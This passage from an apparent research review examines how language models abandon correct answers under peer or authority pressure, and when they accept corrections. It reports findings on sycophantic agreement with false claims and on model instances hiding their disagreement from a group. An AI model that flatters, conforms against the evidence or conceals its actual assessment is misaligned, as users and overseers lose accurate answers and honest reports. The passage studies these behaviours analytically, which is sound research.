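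Hao, Wu and colleagues (*Not All Flips Are Conformity*, 2026) showed five copies of GPT-4o each other's real answers. They also asked every copy to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, and 37% of answers changed. After setting those aside, they compared harmful revisions with beneficial ones in cases where at least one peer had the correct answer. They weighted the cases so that the copies' first answers had equal peer support on both sides of the comparison.

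| Experiment | Correct answers overturned (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, four small models | 62.9 | 51.5 |
| Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU | 22.8 | 59.6 |
| Hussain and Nielbo, GPQA | 54.8 | 70.0 |
| Hussain and Nielbo, SimpleQA | 71.0 | 94.3 |
| Ni, note without reasons, first answer hidden | 27.6 | 80.2 |
| Ni, note without reasons, first answer and reasoning shown | 1.9 | 23.3 |
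| Hao and colleagues, copies of GPT-4o | 24.4 | 33.1 |

Corrections are more common than harmful revisions in every row except the first. The rows differ too much to rank, and some of the corrections would have happened without peers. In Ni's experiment, for example, the model fixed 21.4% of its wrong answers on its own when its first answer was hidden. Even after subtracting such changes, correct notes corrected the model much more often than wrong notes misled it.

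It is therefore not a general rule that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Qu and colleagues do show that a unanimous wrong panel can make some small models abandon most of their correct answers, and that those models don't favour the correct answer when their own is wrong.

### How often the panel has to be right

A model that fixes a large share of its mistakes can still lose accuracy overall, since an accurate model has few mistakes to fix. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives an example from 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2 solved 419 of them on its own. After reading the weaker model Mistral's worked solution to each problem, it fixed 32 of its 81 mistakes (40%) but spoiled 114 of its 419 correct answers (27%), so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

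The rates that Qu and colleagues measured show how reliable a panel has to be. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right alone and then meets a unanimous panel on each one, and let q be the share of panels that are right. Wrong panels overturn 62.9% of the correct answers that they contradict, so the model loses 70 × (1 − q) × 0.629 correct answers. Right panels fix 51.5% of its mistakes, so it gains 30 × q × 0.515. The two are equal when

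q = (70 × 0.629) / (70 × 0.629 + 30 × 0.515) ≈ 0.74.

The model therefore gains more correct answers than it loses only if the panels are right more than about 74% of the time. If they are right 70% of the time, as often as the model itself, it loses about 13 correct answers and gains 11. If they are right 80% of the time, it loses about 9 and gains 12.

Most of that 74% comes from the model's own accuracy. If the harmful and beneficial rates were equal, the panels would still have to be right 70% of the time to break even, so the difference between the rates adds only four points. With the original, unequal rates, the break-even point for a model that gets 90 questions right on its own is about 92%.

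The calculation assumes that the panels' errors are independent of the model's, so that a panel is right as often on the 30 questions the model gets wrong as on the other 70. A panel made up of copies of the model would violate this assumption because their errors are correlated. The calculation also assumes that the model never abandons a correct answer when the panel agrees with it. Qu and colleagues recorded some such changes, which would raise the break-even point.

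Four models had break-even points ranging from 69% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for Gemma-2-9B. The MMLU rates from Hussain and Nielbo give a break-even point of only about 50%. A panel can therefore help one model and harm another that is equally accurate.

The threshold for revision to help is much higher when a reviewer contradicts every answer. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to settle it. A second assistant then always gave the opposite answer, so it was right exactly when the model was wrong. If the model's accuracy is a, revising helps only if the model changes its wrong answers at more than a/(1 − a) times the rate at which it changes its correct ones. At 90% accuracy, that is nine times the rate. None of the five models met this threshold when the other assistant was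 introduced as a specialist, and their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 points. In a smaller test of four newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 met it.

### Authority labels and committed peers

Qu and colleagues also labeled some peers with a role such as "team leader" or "research director". In mixed panels, labeling one peer this way raised harmful revisions from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial ones from 32.7% to 30.4%. In unanimous panels, a label raised harmful revisions by 2.1 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.5.

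They then increased the number of labelled peers from one to five. The models switched to the labelled peers' answer about 30 points more often when it was correct and 28 points more often when it was wrong, which Qu and colleagues interpret as deference to authority regardless of accuracy. But the design doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. All the labelled peers gave one answer and all the ordinary peers gave the opposing one, so adding labelled peers also turned their answer from the minority view into the majority view. Models that ignored the labels and followed the majority would show the same pattern.

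Tang and Lin tested the effect of labeling a disagreeing assistant a specialist, keeping the question, the passage and the model's first answer fixed. GPT-4o-mini gave up 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when it was labeled a specialist. The label made four of the five models change their answers more often and Gemini 2.0 Flash less often. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points for GPT-4o-mini to a gain of 2.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In another test, the anonymous and specialist assistants gave the same two-sentence argument, and the label still raised the revision rate by an average of 2 points across the four newer models.

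The effect was much larger in Ni's experiment with Qwen3.5-27B. On questions the model otherwise almost never missed, attributing a wrong note to the session organiser or a professor instead of another participant raised its error rate by about 10 points. When the note included a false explanation, the increase was about 25 points. The organiser and the professor had nearly the same effect.

Qu and colleagues also varied how many of the six peers committed to an answer while the rest said they were unsure. They split the committed peers evenly between correct and wrong answers. The share of answers that changed was 25.3% with no committed peers, 31.2% with two, 31.5% with four and 34.9% with six. They describe this as a rising effect with diminishing returns, but the pattern differed between models. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 7.4% with no committed peers to 30.1% with two and then stayed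 level, while Llama-3.1-8B changed fewer answers with six committed peers than with none.

### Asking the model to think again

An obvious remedy is to make the model reason before it adopts its peers' answer. Qu and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, the model wrote a short chain of thought with each answer. In the second, called reflect-then-revise, the model answered as usual after seeing its peers' answers, and the researchers then prompted it to reflect on the whole conversation and answer again. The table combines panels with and without an authority label.

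| Prompt | Harmful, all-wrong (%) | Beneficial, all-correct (%) | Break-even for a model right on 70 of 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9 | 52.7 | 74 |
| Chain of thought | 36.5 | 32.5 | 72 |
| Reflect-then-revise | 41.2 | 33.4 | 74 |

Both remedies prevented many harmful revisions, but they also prevented nearly the same proportion of beneficial ones, so the panels would still have to be right almost as often for following them to improve accuracy. Reflection mostly returned the model to its first answer. It undid 47.9% of harmful revisions and 29.8% of beneficial ones, so it was somewhat selective but far from reliable.

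The chain-of-thought figures are harder to interpret because the models also reasoned before their first answers. This reasoning can change which questions they initially get wrong, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to fix. It also remained visible to the models when the peers' answers arrived. When all the peers were correct, the models kept 50.3% of their wrong answers with chain of thought, compared with 27.4% without it. Ni's results suggest that the visible reasoning was partly responsible. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a correction given without reasons 80.2% of the time when its earlier reasoning was hidden, but only 23.3% of the time when it was shown.

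Hussain and Nielbo found a similar trade-off in larger models. They tested five instructions or changes to the peer group that demanded an immediate answer, including one written to avoid favouring either side. Each one that clearly helped models keep correct answers also made them less likely to accept corrections. The most protective, which told the model to reconsider the question on its own merits, saved 7.9% of correct MMLU answers but lost 15.3% of the possible corrections. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) points out that a revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. An instruction therefore can't block only the harmful revisions unless the model has some way to tell when its first answer was right.

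When an answer can be derived, reasoning through the question can help models both resist wrong peers and accept right ones. Hussain and Nielbo asked models to reason step by step before answering, with their peers' answers in view but no earlier reasoning of their own. In the 20 MMLU subjects where answers can usually be derived, such as mathematics and physics, the share of correct answers the models kept rose by 7.2 percentage points, and the share of corrections they accepted rose by 9.6 points. In the 37 subjects that rely mainly on recall, neither rate changed detectably. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across datasets, which calls for some caution, although an independent rater who didn't know the results classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

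## Whether a model can tell its bad concessions from its good ones

Telling a model to resist its peers blocks good revisions along with bad ones. Another option is to let the model revise freely, then use a filter to restore its first answer only when the revision was harmful. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Yibo Hu of the Illinois Institute of Technology argues that such a filter can be no better than the model's ability to tell when it is right, and that this ability is too poor to rely on. Hu also argues that the same weakness lets groups of models settle on shared errors. The limit on filters is real but less severe than the title suggests. Whether a group can escape a shared error seems to depend largely on whether its members have anything new to tell each other.

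### From filtering to self-knowledge

The argument concerns a model that has just changed its answer after seeing what its peers chose:

1. If the first answer was right, the change was harmful, since each question has only one right answer. If the first answer was wrong, the change did no harm.
2. A filter for harmful revisions therefore has to pick out the cases in which the first answer was right.
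3. The filter has no answer key. It has only signals from the model, such as its stated confidence, the probability it gives each option, or its activations (the numbers it computes internally).
4. So the filter can't separate harmful revisions from the rest any better than those signals separate right first answers from wrong ones.

In one of Hu's examples, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in someone's hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched to the reverse answer after seeing that three peers had all chosen it. To block that switch, a filter would need some sign that the first answer was right. That the model deferred to three peers isn't such a sign, because models also defer when their first answer is wrong.

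Hu counts every change from a wrong answer as beneficial, even a change to another wrong answer. This overstates how many revisions are worth keeping, but the argument still holds, because blocking a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy.

Hu measures separation with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if the model is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

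A filter also needs a threshold to act on such a score. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold lies midway between them, an AUROC of 0.64 means that the filter blocks 60% of harmful revisions and 40% of beneficial ones. With an AUROC of 0.89, it blocks 81% of harmful revisions and 19% of beneficial ones.

### How well the models knew when they were right

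In the experiments, a model answered a multiple-choice question alone, then answered it again after seeing a summary of how many peers had chosen another option. The summary sometimes included the peers' average confidence. The peers always disagreed with the model and never gave reasons. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

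Across six model families, models' AUROC for judging their own correctness ranged from 0.64 (Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA) to 0.89 (Qwen2.5-7B on ARC). Larger models were not consistently better at this. Within the Qwen2.5 series, the 1.5B model was near chance and the 7B model scored 0.78, while the 72B model scored 0.81 on ARC and 0.67 on TruthfulQA. On mathematics problems without answer options, two models scored between 0.58 and 0.85.

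Those figures cover all the questions, but a filter only has to work on the ones where the model changed its answer. Hu measured performance on those questions for four models and found AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.86. In seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, telling good revisions from bad ones was no easier than judging correctness across all the questions. The exception was Gemma-2-9B on ARC, where the model changed only 35 answers.

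More elaborate filters did little better:

- A confidence gate calibrated to catch about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones. It had no advantage over plain confidence.
- A probe, meaning a small classifier trained on activations, scored about 0.61 in its simplest form. A version built on how peer pressure shifted the activations in later layers scored 0.81 to 0.83, close to the best scores for judging correctness.
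- Combining three confidence signals gave an AUROC 0.05 lower, on average, than the best single signal.
- A classifier that read Qwen2.5-7B's written reasons for 452 revisions scored 0.46, which is about chance.

The written reasons may be more useful than that last score suggests, because the classifier worked from word frequencies and could not tell whether a reason was sound. A reader who knows some physics would notice that heat doesn't flow from an ice cube to a hand, but that knowledge would come from outside the model.

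### Steering the model's activations

Besides reading the activations, Hu tried changing them with a method called steering. Steering takes the average difference between a model's activations when it is right and when it is wrong, then adds a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model answers. If steering specifically helped the model keep its correct answers, harmful revisions would fall much more than beneficial ones. The table gives the change in each revision rate, in percentage points.

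| Steering strength | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, beneficial | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful | Qwen2.5-3B, beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −9.4 | −18.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| −1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +1.7 | +1.3 |
| +1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −7.4 | −4.7 |
| +2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| +4 | −7.5 | −3.8 | −63.1 | −30.3 |

Hu concludes that steering changes how often a model revises but not which answers it revises. The two rates stayed within three points of each other at strengths between −1 and +1, but Llama's rates hardly changed in that range, so they had little chance to diverge.

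Steering affected Qwen2.5-3B much more, and it reduced harmful revisions more than beneficial ones. Without steering, the model revised 96% of its correct answers and 98% of its wrong ones. At +4 it revised about 33% and 68%, so steering blocked roughly two thirds of the harmful revisions and under a third of the beneficial ones. Hu rejects steering as a usable way to limit conformity because it blocks beneficial revisions, but any imperfect filter would block some. On the bell-curve assumption, steering is about as selective as a filter with an AUROC of 0.74. That is consistent with the proposed ceiling, but not with the claim that the two kinds of revision rise and fall together.

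Other researchers have steered more selectively in work on models agreeing with a user rather than with peers. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) changed how often Qwen3-30B agreed with users' false claims by an average of 16.6 points, while changing its agreement with true claims and its use of praise by about one point. Their main tests used only questions the model could already answer, where it has the self-knowledge that selective steering requires. Steering still worked without that restriction, but it was less selective.

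*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) used a single direction to make Llama-3-8B disagree more. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, and agreement with well-established facts fell by 14%. Most of the sycophantic items were matters of taste, such as whether cats are better than dogs, so the model's opinions on them may have been weaker than its belief that the Earth is round.

### How firm the ceiling is

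The proposition is true by definition, as Hu acknowledges, so how much it matters in practice depends on how well models can distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The measured scores can't establish that limit, because a better method might extract more from the same model. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models that write long chains of thought. One probe scored above 0.9 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. But probes often lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. For a smaller model, a probe trained on school mathematics scored 0.82 on similar problems and 0.56 on logic puzzles.

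Probes can also succeed by recognising hard questions. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, controlled for this by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe read the start of the model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, and ranked the right one higher 74% of the time. So the activations carried some information beyond difficulty, at least in the one small model and logic task Kirin tested. Kirin also tried to use this information to improve the model's answers, but none of the attempts succeeded.

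AUROCs for stated confidence in newer models don't exceed Hu's range. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tested 33 models on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and found AUROCs from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude Opus series improved from 0.708 (version 4.1) to 0.798 (version 4.5), then levelled off. Some recent models rarely express doubt. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%, but only about 82% of those answers were right. Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely.

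An imperfect filter can still help. Suppose 74 of 100 revisions are harmful and 26 beneficial, close to the split among the 452 revisions with written reasons. Accepting them all would mean a net loss of 48 correct answers. With the threshold described above, a filter with an AUROC of 0.89 lets through 14 harmful revisions and 21 beneficial ones, a net gain of seven. A filter with an AUROC of 0.64 lets through 30 harmful and 16 beneficial, a net loss of 14, so ignoring the peers would be better. The range that Hu treats as one ceiling therefore includes both useful and useless filters.

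The ceiling also applies only to signals from the model itself. A filter can exceed it with new evidence, which Hu suggests getting by looking up a source, using a tool or solving the problem again from scratch. A peer's explanation can also be new evidence, which may be why true explanations helped so much in Ni's experiment. Even a bare answer from a peer can help. Hu's scripted peers contradicted the model whether it was right or wrong, so their disagreement was no evidence of whether its first answer was right. Real peers who are usually right, and who don't share the model's mistakes, would contradict its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so a filter could use their disagreement as evidence.

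### When most of a group starts out wrong

Hu then let groups of instances revise each other's answers over three rounds. Depending on the run, groups that started mostly right reached the correct consensus 94% to 100% of the time on ARC and 71% to 100% on TruthfulQA. Groups that started mostly wrong reached it at most 36% of the time on ARC and 32% on TruthfulQA, and in some runs never.

The tipping point between the two outcomes lies below one half, because wrong instances don't all choose the same wrong answer. Let *p* be the share of the group that starts out right, μ the share of the wrong instances that choose the most popular wrong answer, and *r* the average confidence of the wrong instances divided by that of the right ones. If instances adopt the answer with the most support, weighted by confidence, the right answer wins when *p* is greater than μ*r*(1 − *p*). The tipping point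 is therefore

*p\** = μ*r* / (1 + μ*r*).

Hu measured μ at about 0.61 and *r* at about 0.95, which puts the predicted tipping point near 0.37. Across the four models, the predicted point ranged from 0.357 to 0.391, close to where the groups' outcomes changed, even though Hu hadn't fitted the formula to those outcomes.

The formula amounts to a vote count, so a poll taken before the discussion would often have picked the same answer. Showing or hiding confidence made no difference to how often groups settled on an error. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for groups of three that began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous. In 73% to 83% of these cases, the group settled on the initial majority's answer, and doing so was also the most common source of unanimous errors. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), 23.9% of the 1,963 questions on which instances initially disagreed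 ended in a unanimous wrong answer.

According to Hu, groups can't recover because no member can tell which of its own revisions to refuse. To see how much a filter for bad revisions would help, Hu simulated groups with at least four wrong members for every right one. Without a filter, all of the groups settled on the wrong answer. With a filter, that share fell to 98% at an AUROC of 0.64, 41% at 0.89, and 5% at about 0.96. Hu concludes that a realistic filter barely helps, but one at 0.89, the top of the measured range, would keep more than half of these groups from settling on the wrong answer.

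Two obvious remedies failed in the live groups. Raising the number of instances from 6 to 24 had no effect on how often they settled on an error, and groups of different models were less accurate than their best member in every run. When only a minority started with the right answer, the rest outvoted it 71% to 100% of the time, although each run had only about 5 to 21 such questions.

Hu contrasts these minorities with Asch's ally, whose one correct answer let the subject break with the majority. But Asch's subject could already see which line matched, and the ally only made it easier to say so. In Hu's groups, most members begin with the wrong answer, so a correct dissenter has to change their minds without giving reasons. Correct instances do much better when they start in the majority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), such instances ended up right over 97% of the time.

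### Groups that recover

In *Physics of Agents* (2026), by contrast, the majority vote of groups that exchanged messages tended to shift towards the correct option on questions with a known answer.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when this can happen. An instance that disagrees with the majority it sees either states the majority's answer, with probability *c*, or states its own. If it hides its disagreement, it adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability *a*. If it states its own answer, others may reconsider theirs, and so may the instance itself. The net correction rate, γ, is positive when reconsidering leads to the right answer more often than not. A small correct minority then grows if (1 − *c*)γ is greater than *ca*, which means that *c* has to be below

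*c\** = γ / (γ + *a*).

For example, if γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, a group can recover when its members hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues assume that an instance usually ends up right when it reconsiders, while in Hu's model it just adopts the best-supported answer. Each study's experiment also favours its own assumption. Mansuri and colleagues gave each member different clues that identified the correct answer only when combined, so members had something new to tell each other. Hu's groups saw only how many members had chosen each option.

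Groups did not always recover, even when they had new clues to share. Discussion helped less the further a group's withholding rate rose above its threshold, and forcing instances to always state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the benefit. Models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less often but were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately. That lowered their threshold so much that their withholding rate stayed above it even when they were told to answer honestly.

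### Thousands of instances and no right answer

Although the result was flat from 6 to 24 instances, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that group size can matter a great deal on a very different task. In that task, two instances drawn at random from a population each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each then sees what the other chose and remembers its last five encounters. Neither word is correct, but a population can still settle on one of them as a convention.

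To study large populations, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then simulated the encounters from those probabilities. Populations of GPT-4o instances choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three instances, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. The outcome became certain with only two instances when Llama 3.1 chose between "short" and "tall", but took about 10,000 when Qwen QwQ-32B chose between "Black" and "White".

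A few chance matches early on can decide which word everyone adopts in a small population. Chance matters less as the population grows, and in a large one the outcome is decided by a slight tendency in how the model responds to its past encounters. This tendency may differ from what a single instance prefers before any interaction. Interaction strengthened some initial preferences, reversed a few, and created new ones where a single instance was neutral.

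The two experiments differ in design as well as in whether a right answer exists. Hu's instances saw a summary of the group's answers and had three rounds to revise their own, while Flint and colleagues' instances met one partner at a time for up to 1,000 rounds. Hu tested groups of 6 to 24 instances, and Flint and colleagues simulated populations from two instances to thousands. In GPT-4o populations, agreement on "African" rose from 72% with 10 instances to 98% with 100, so a test that stopped at 24 could have missed much of the change.

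Group size may matter for factual questions too, by affecting which answer most instances start with. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a hard question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. If the instances answer independently, the chance that most of them start out wrong is 68% in a group of five, 85% in a group of 25 and 98% in a group of 101. On an easy question, which the model usually gets right, a larger group is more likely to start with a correct majority. Hu sorted groups by how they started, which would hide this effect.

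This arithmetic can't explain the reversals that Flint and colleagues found, because it only magnifies what a single instance already tends to choose. A single instance of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay", so a test of one instance or a group of five would have missed the reversal.

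## What a model still represents after it has given in

When a model drops a correct answer to join its peers, its reply doesn't show whether anything else in the model has changed. Researchers distinguish public compliance from private acceptance in people by letting them answer in private. With an open model, they can inspect its activations instead. Ni and Zou (2026) did this with four models in *Silent Dissent* and found that instances that gave in often still represented a fact leading to their original answer. The signal was faint in most of the models, and it isn't enough to show that the instances privately disagreed.

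### Reading a premise instead of the answer

Ni and Zou first tested whether instances that had switched to their peers' letter on a multiple-choice question still ranked their original letter first internally. Only about 6% did. This result can't show that the rest had been persuaded, because the method failed in a control where the stated and original letters were known to differ. In that control, a coordinator told the model which letter to report regardless of its own answer, and the method found the original letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases.

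Ni and Zou then turned to questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model has to get from the Sagrada Familia to Spain, which they call the bridge, and from Spain to Madrid. Nobody in the conversation mentions Spain, so a model that represents it must have worked it out. Because Spain isn't the answer, a model can still represent it while writing "Rome".

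The model first completed the statement alone. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asked the model to complete the statement again. Rome is the correct answer to another question in the set, whose bridge is Italy. Ni and Zou read the model's activations just before its second answer began.

They used only questions for which a model could complete each step and the whole statement, about 3% to 9% of a set of roughly 45,600. Besides capitals, the questions covered universities and birthplaces, such as which country a person's city of birth is in. Three of the four models never gave in on a question about a capital, so the Sagrada Familia question is a better example of the design than of the results.

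### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next.

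The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer from there. If *h* is the residual stream at that layer, *W* is the fixed matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling, then

logit lens = softmax(*W* norm(*h*)),

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that this assumes a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. That assumption makes the logit lens unreliable in early layers, and on some models it fails entirely.

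The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the layers in between. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer alters it at the last layer. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over a thousand texts to get one matrix *J* for each layer, which gives

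J-lens = softmax(*W* norm(*J h*)).

If *J* leaves *h* unchanged, this is the same as the logit lens. The averaging picks out words that an activation tends to make the model say in many contexts, either immediately or later.

The J-lens can reveal a middle step that a model uses. When Claude models completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer matching the new middle step 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

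### What the four models kept

Ni and Zou counted how often the original bridge appeared among the 100 highest-ranked tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted how often a control entity did. The control was the bridge of an unrelated question of the same kind, for example France, which nobody in the conversation had any reason to mention. Without this subtraction, a model about to output the name of some country might appear to still represent the right one.

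The bridge score is this result averaged over a set of layers chosen in advance. A score of 0.24 means the original bridge reached the top 100 more often than the control by 24 percentage points. The table shows the results with three peers.

| Model | Gave in (%) | Bridge score when peers agreed with the model | Bridge score when it gave in | Same, with the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
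| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

On the same questions, every model represented the bridge less strongly after giving in than when its peers agreed. The score fell to 89% of its value with agreeing peers for Qwen3.5-4B, 52% for Qwen3.6-27B, 28% for Gemma and 6% for Llama. When the questions are not matched, Qwen3.5-4B scores higher after giving in, probably because it gave in on questions whose bridges were already easier to read when it answered alone. That higher score also comes from only 54 cases with 18 different bridges.

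The scores depend heavily on the cut-off. When Ni and Zou counted only the top 10 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell to 0.12 and the others' to zero. With the top 500, even Llama reached 0.21. So the original bridge usually ranks well above an unrelated place but far from the top.

The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens is also less general than it appears in the table. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou chose layers where the J-lens had done better on a separate set of questions. When they compared ranks without a cut-off, the logit lens also placed the original bridge above the control. It did so about as clearly as the J-lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly more clearly in Gemma.

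How the peers argued affected how often models gave in. When peers also stated a wrong bridge, saying that the Sagrada Familia is in Italy and that Italy's capital is Rome, the rate rose to 52% for Gemma, 49% for Qwen3.6-27B and 97% for Llama, but stayed at 8% for Qwen3.5-4B. When the peers named the right country but the wrong capital, Llama gave in only 8% of the time and Qwen3.5-4B never did. Adding peers didn't always increase conformity: Gemma gave in to three peers 25% of the time but to five only 8%.

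### Hiding the model's earlier answer

In the main experiment, the model's first answer stayed in the conversation, so the model might have recovered the bridge from that answer, since "Madrid" suggests Spain. To test this, Ni and Zou repeated the second round with the first answer either replaced with the words "(answer submitted)" or removed. When it was removed, the model seemed to be answering for the first time after hearing its peers.

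| Model | Gave in, answer visible (%) | Gave in, hidden (%) | Gave in, removed (%) | Bridge score, visible | Bridge score, hidden | Bridge score, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 89 | 62 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 36 | 43 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 73 | 77 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 71 | 60 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

When Ni and Zou hid the first answer, all four models still represented the original bridge as they gave in, so they can work it out from the question alone. Seeing the first answer does contribute in Qwen3.5-4B, whose bridge score fell by 0.44 on the same questions without it. Llama's score rose by 0.23, so its near-zero score in the main experiment doesn't mean that it always loses the bridge when it conforms.

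Hiding the model's own answer also raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%, with smaller increases for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma. Deutsch and Gerard's students similarly conformed less when they had written their own answers down. Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden. It was also the only model to receive the experiment as a chat, with the peers' statements in a user's message, so it may have treated them as a correction of the answer it had just given. Ni and Zou didn't test that explanation.

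An earlier experiment supports the majority pattern. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it that another model had picked the other one. It switched 39.2% of the time when it could see its first answer and 85.0% when it couldn't. When its first answer was hidden, the model sometimes switched even without advice, so some of those switches were noise.

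The model wasn't simply copying its first answer. In an easy task where the model had to pick the even number out of two, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced its visible answer with a wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer. The visible answer also had to be its own, as the effect disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model.

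Rajasekaran and Vasileiou started every trial in a new chat, while Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in view. Given these results, a difference between their conformity rates may be due as much to this choice as to the models. In a debate among instances, keeping each instance's earlier answer visible would probably reduce conformity in most of these models, but it may also make them worse at accepting corrections, as it did in Ni's experiment with Qwen3.5-27B. Ni and Zou measured only how often wrong peers misled the models, so their figures don't show which effect is larger.

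### Whether the premise still affects the answer

A bridge that can be read from a model's activations might have no influence on what the model writes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Researchers can test this by changing the activation and checking whether the answer changes.

Ni and Zou took instances that had given in and steered them towards the original bridge by adding its J-lens direction to the residual stream. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely next word in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B. Adding the control bridge's direction had the same effect in 8% and 9% of cases, and adding a random direction in 6% and 5%.

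In these two models, the step from the bridge to the answer still works after the model has given in. The evidence is firmer for the smaller model, because the margins of error for the original and control bridges touch in Qwen3.6-27B. For both models, Ni and Zou chose the best steering strength after seeing the results. Steering towards the bridge had no more effect than the control in Gemma and no effect in Llama. Steering directly towards the original answer worked in all four models, which rules out a general fault in the method. But Ni and Zou didn't try steering towards the bridge in Llama with its first answer hidden, when its bridge was much easier to read.

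Even where steering works, it shows only that the model can use the premise if someone strengthens it, not that the model believes the premise or considers its stated answer false. Ni and Zou make this distinction, and several of their results support it.

Instances that gave in also represented the bridge behind their peers' answer, with scores of 0.40 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 for Gemma and 0.16 for Qwen3.6-27B. The scores were at most 0.03 when a peer merely mentioned the wrong answer and the model kept its own. If representing a bridge meant believing it, these models would tend to believe that the same person was born in two cities. (The scores are averages, and Ni and Zou didn't test whether single instances represented both bridges at once.)

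In another control, a coordinator told every instance to state the wrong answer regardless of what it believed. The order gave them no reason to believe that answer, yet the original bridge's score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the others. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model has abandoned its view. The control also makes the high scores more informative, because it shows that having the Sagrada Familia in the text isn't enough to produce a high score.

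A model can also represent a concept that plays no part in its task. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language Claude named, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

### Studies that find the correct answer gone

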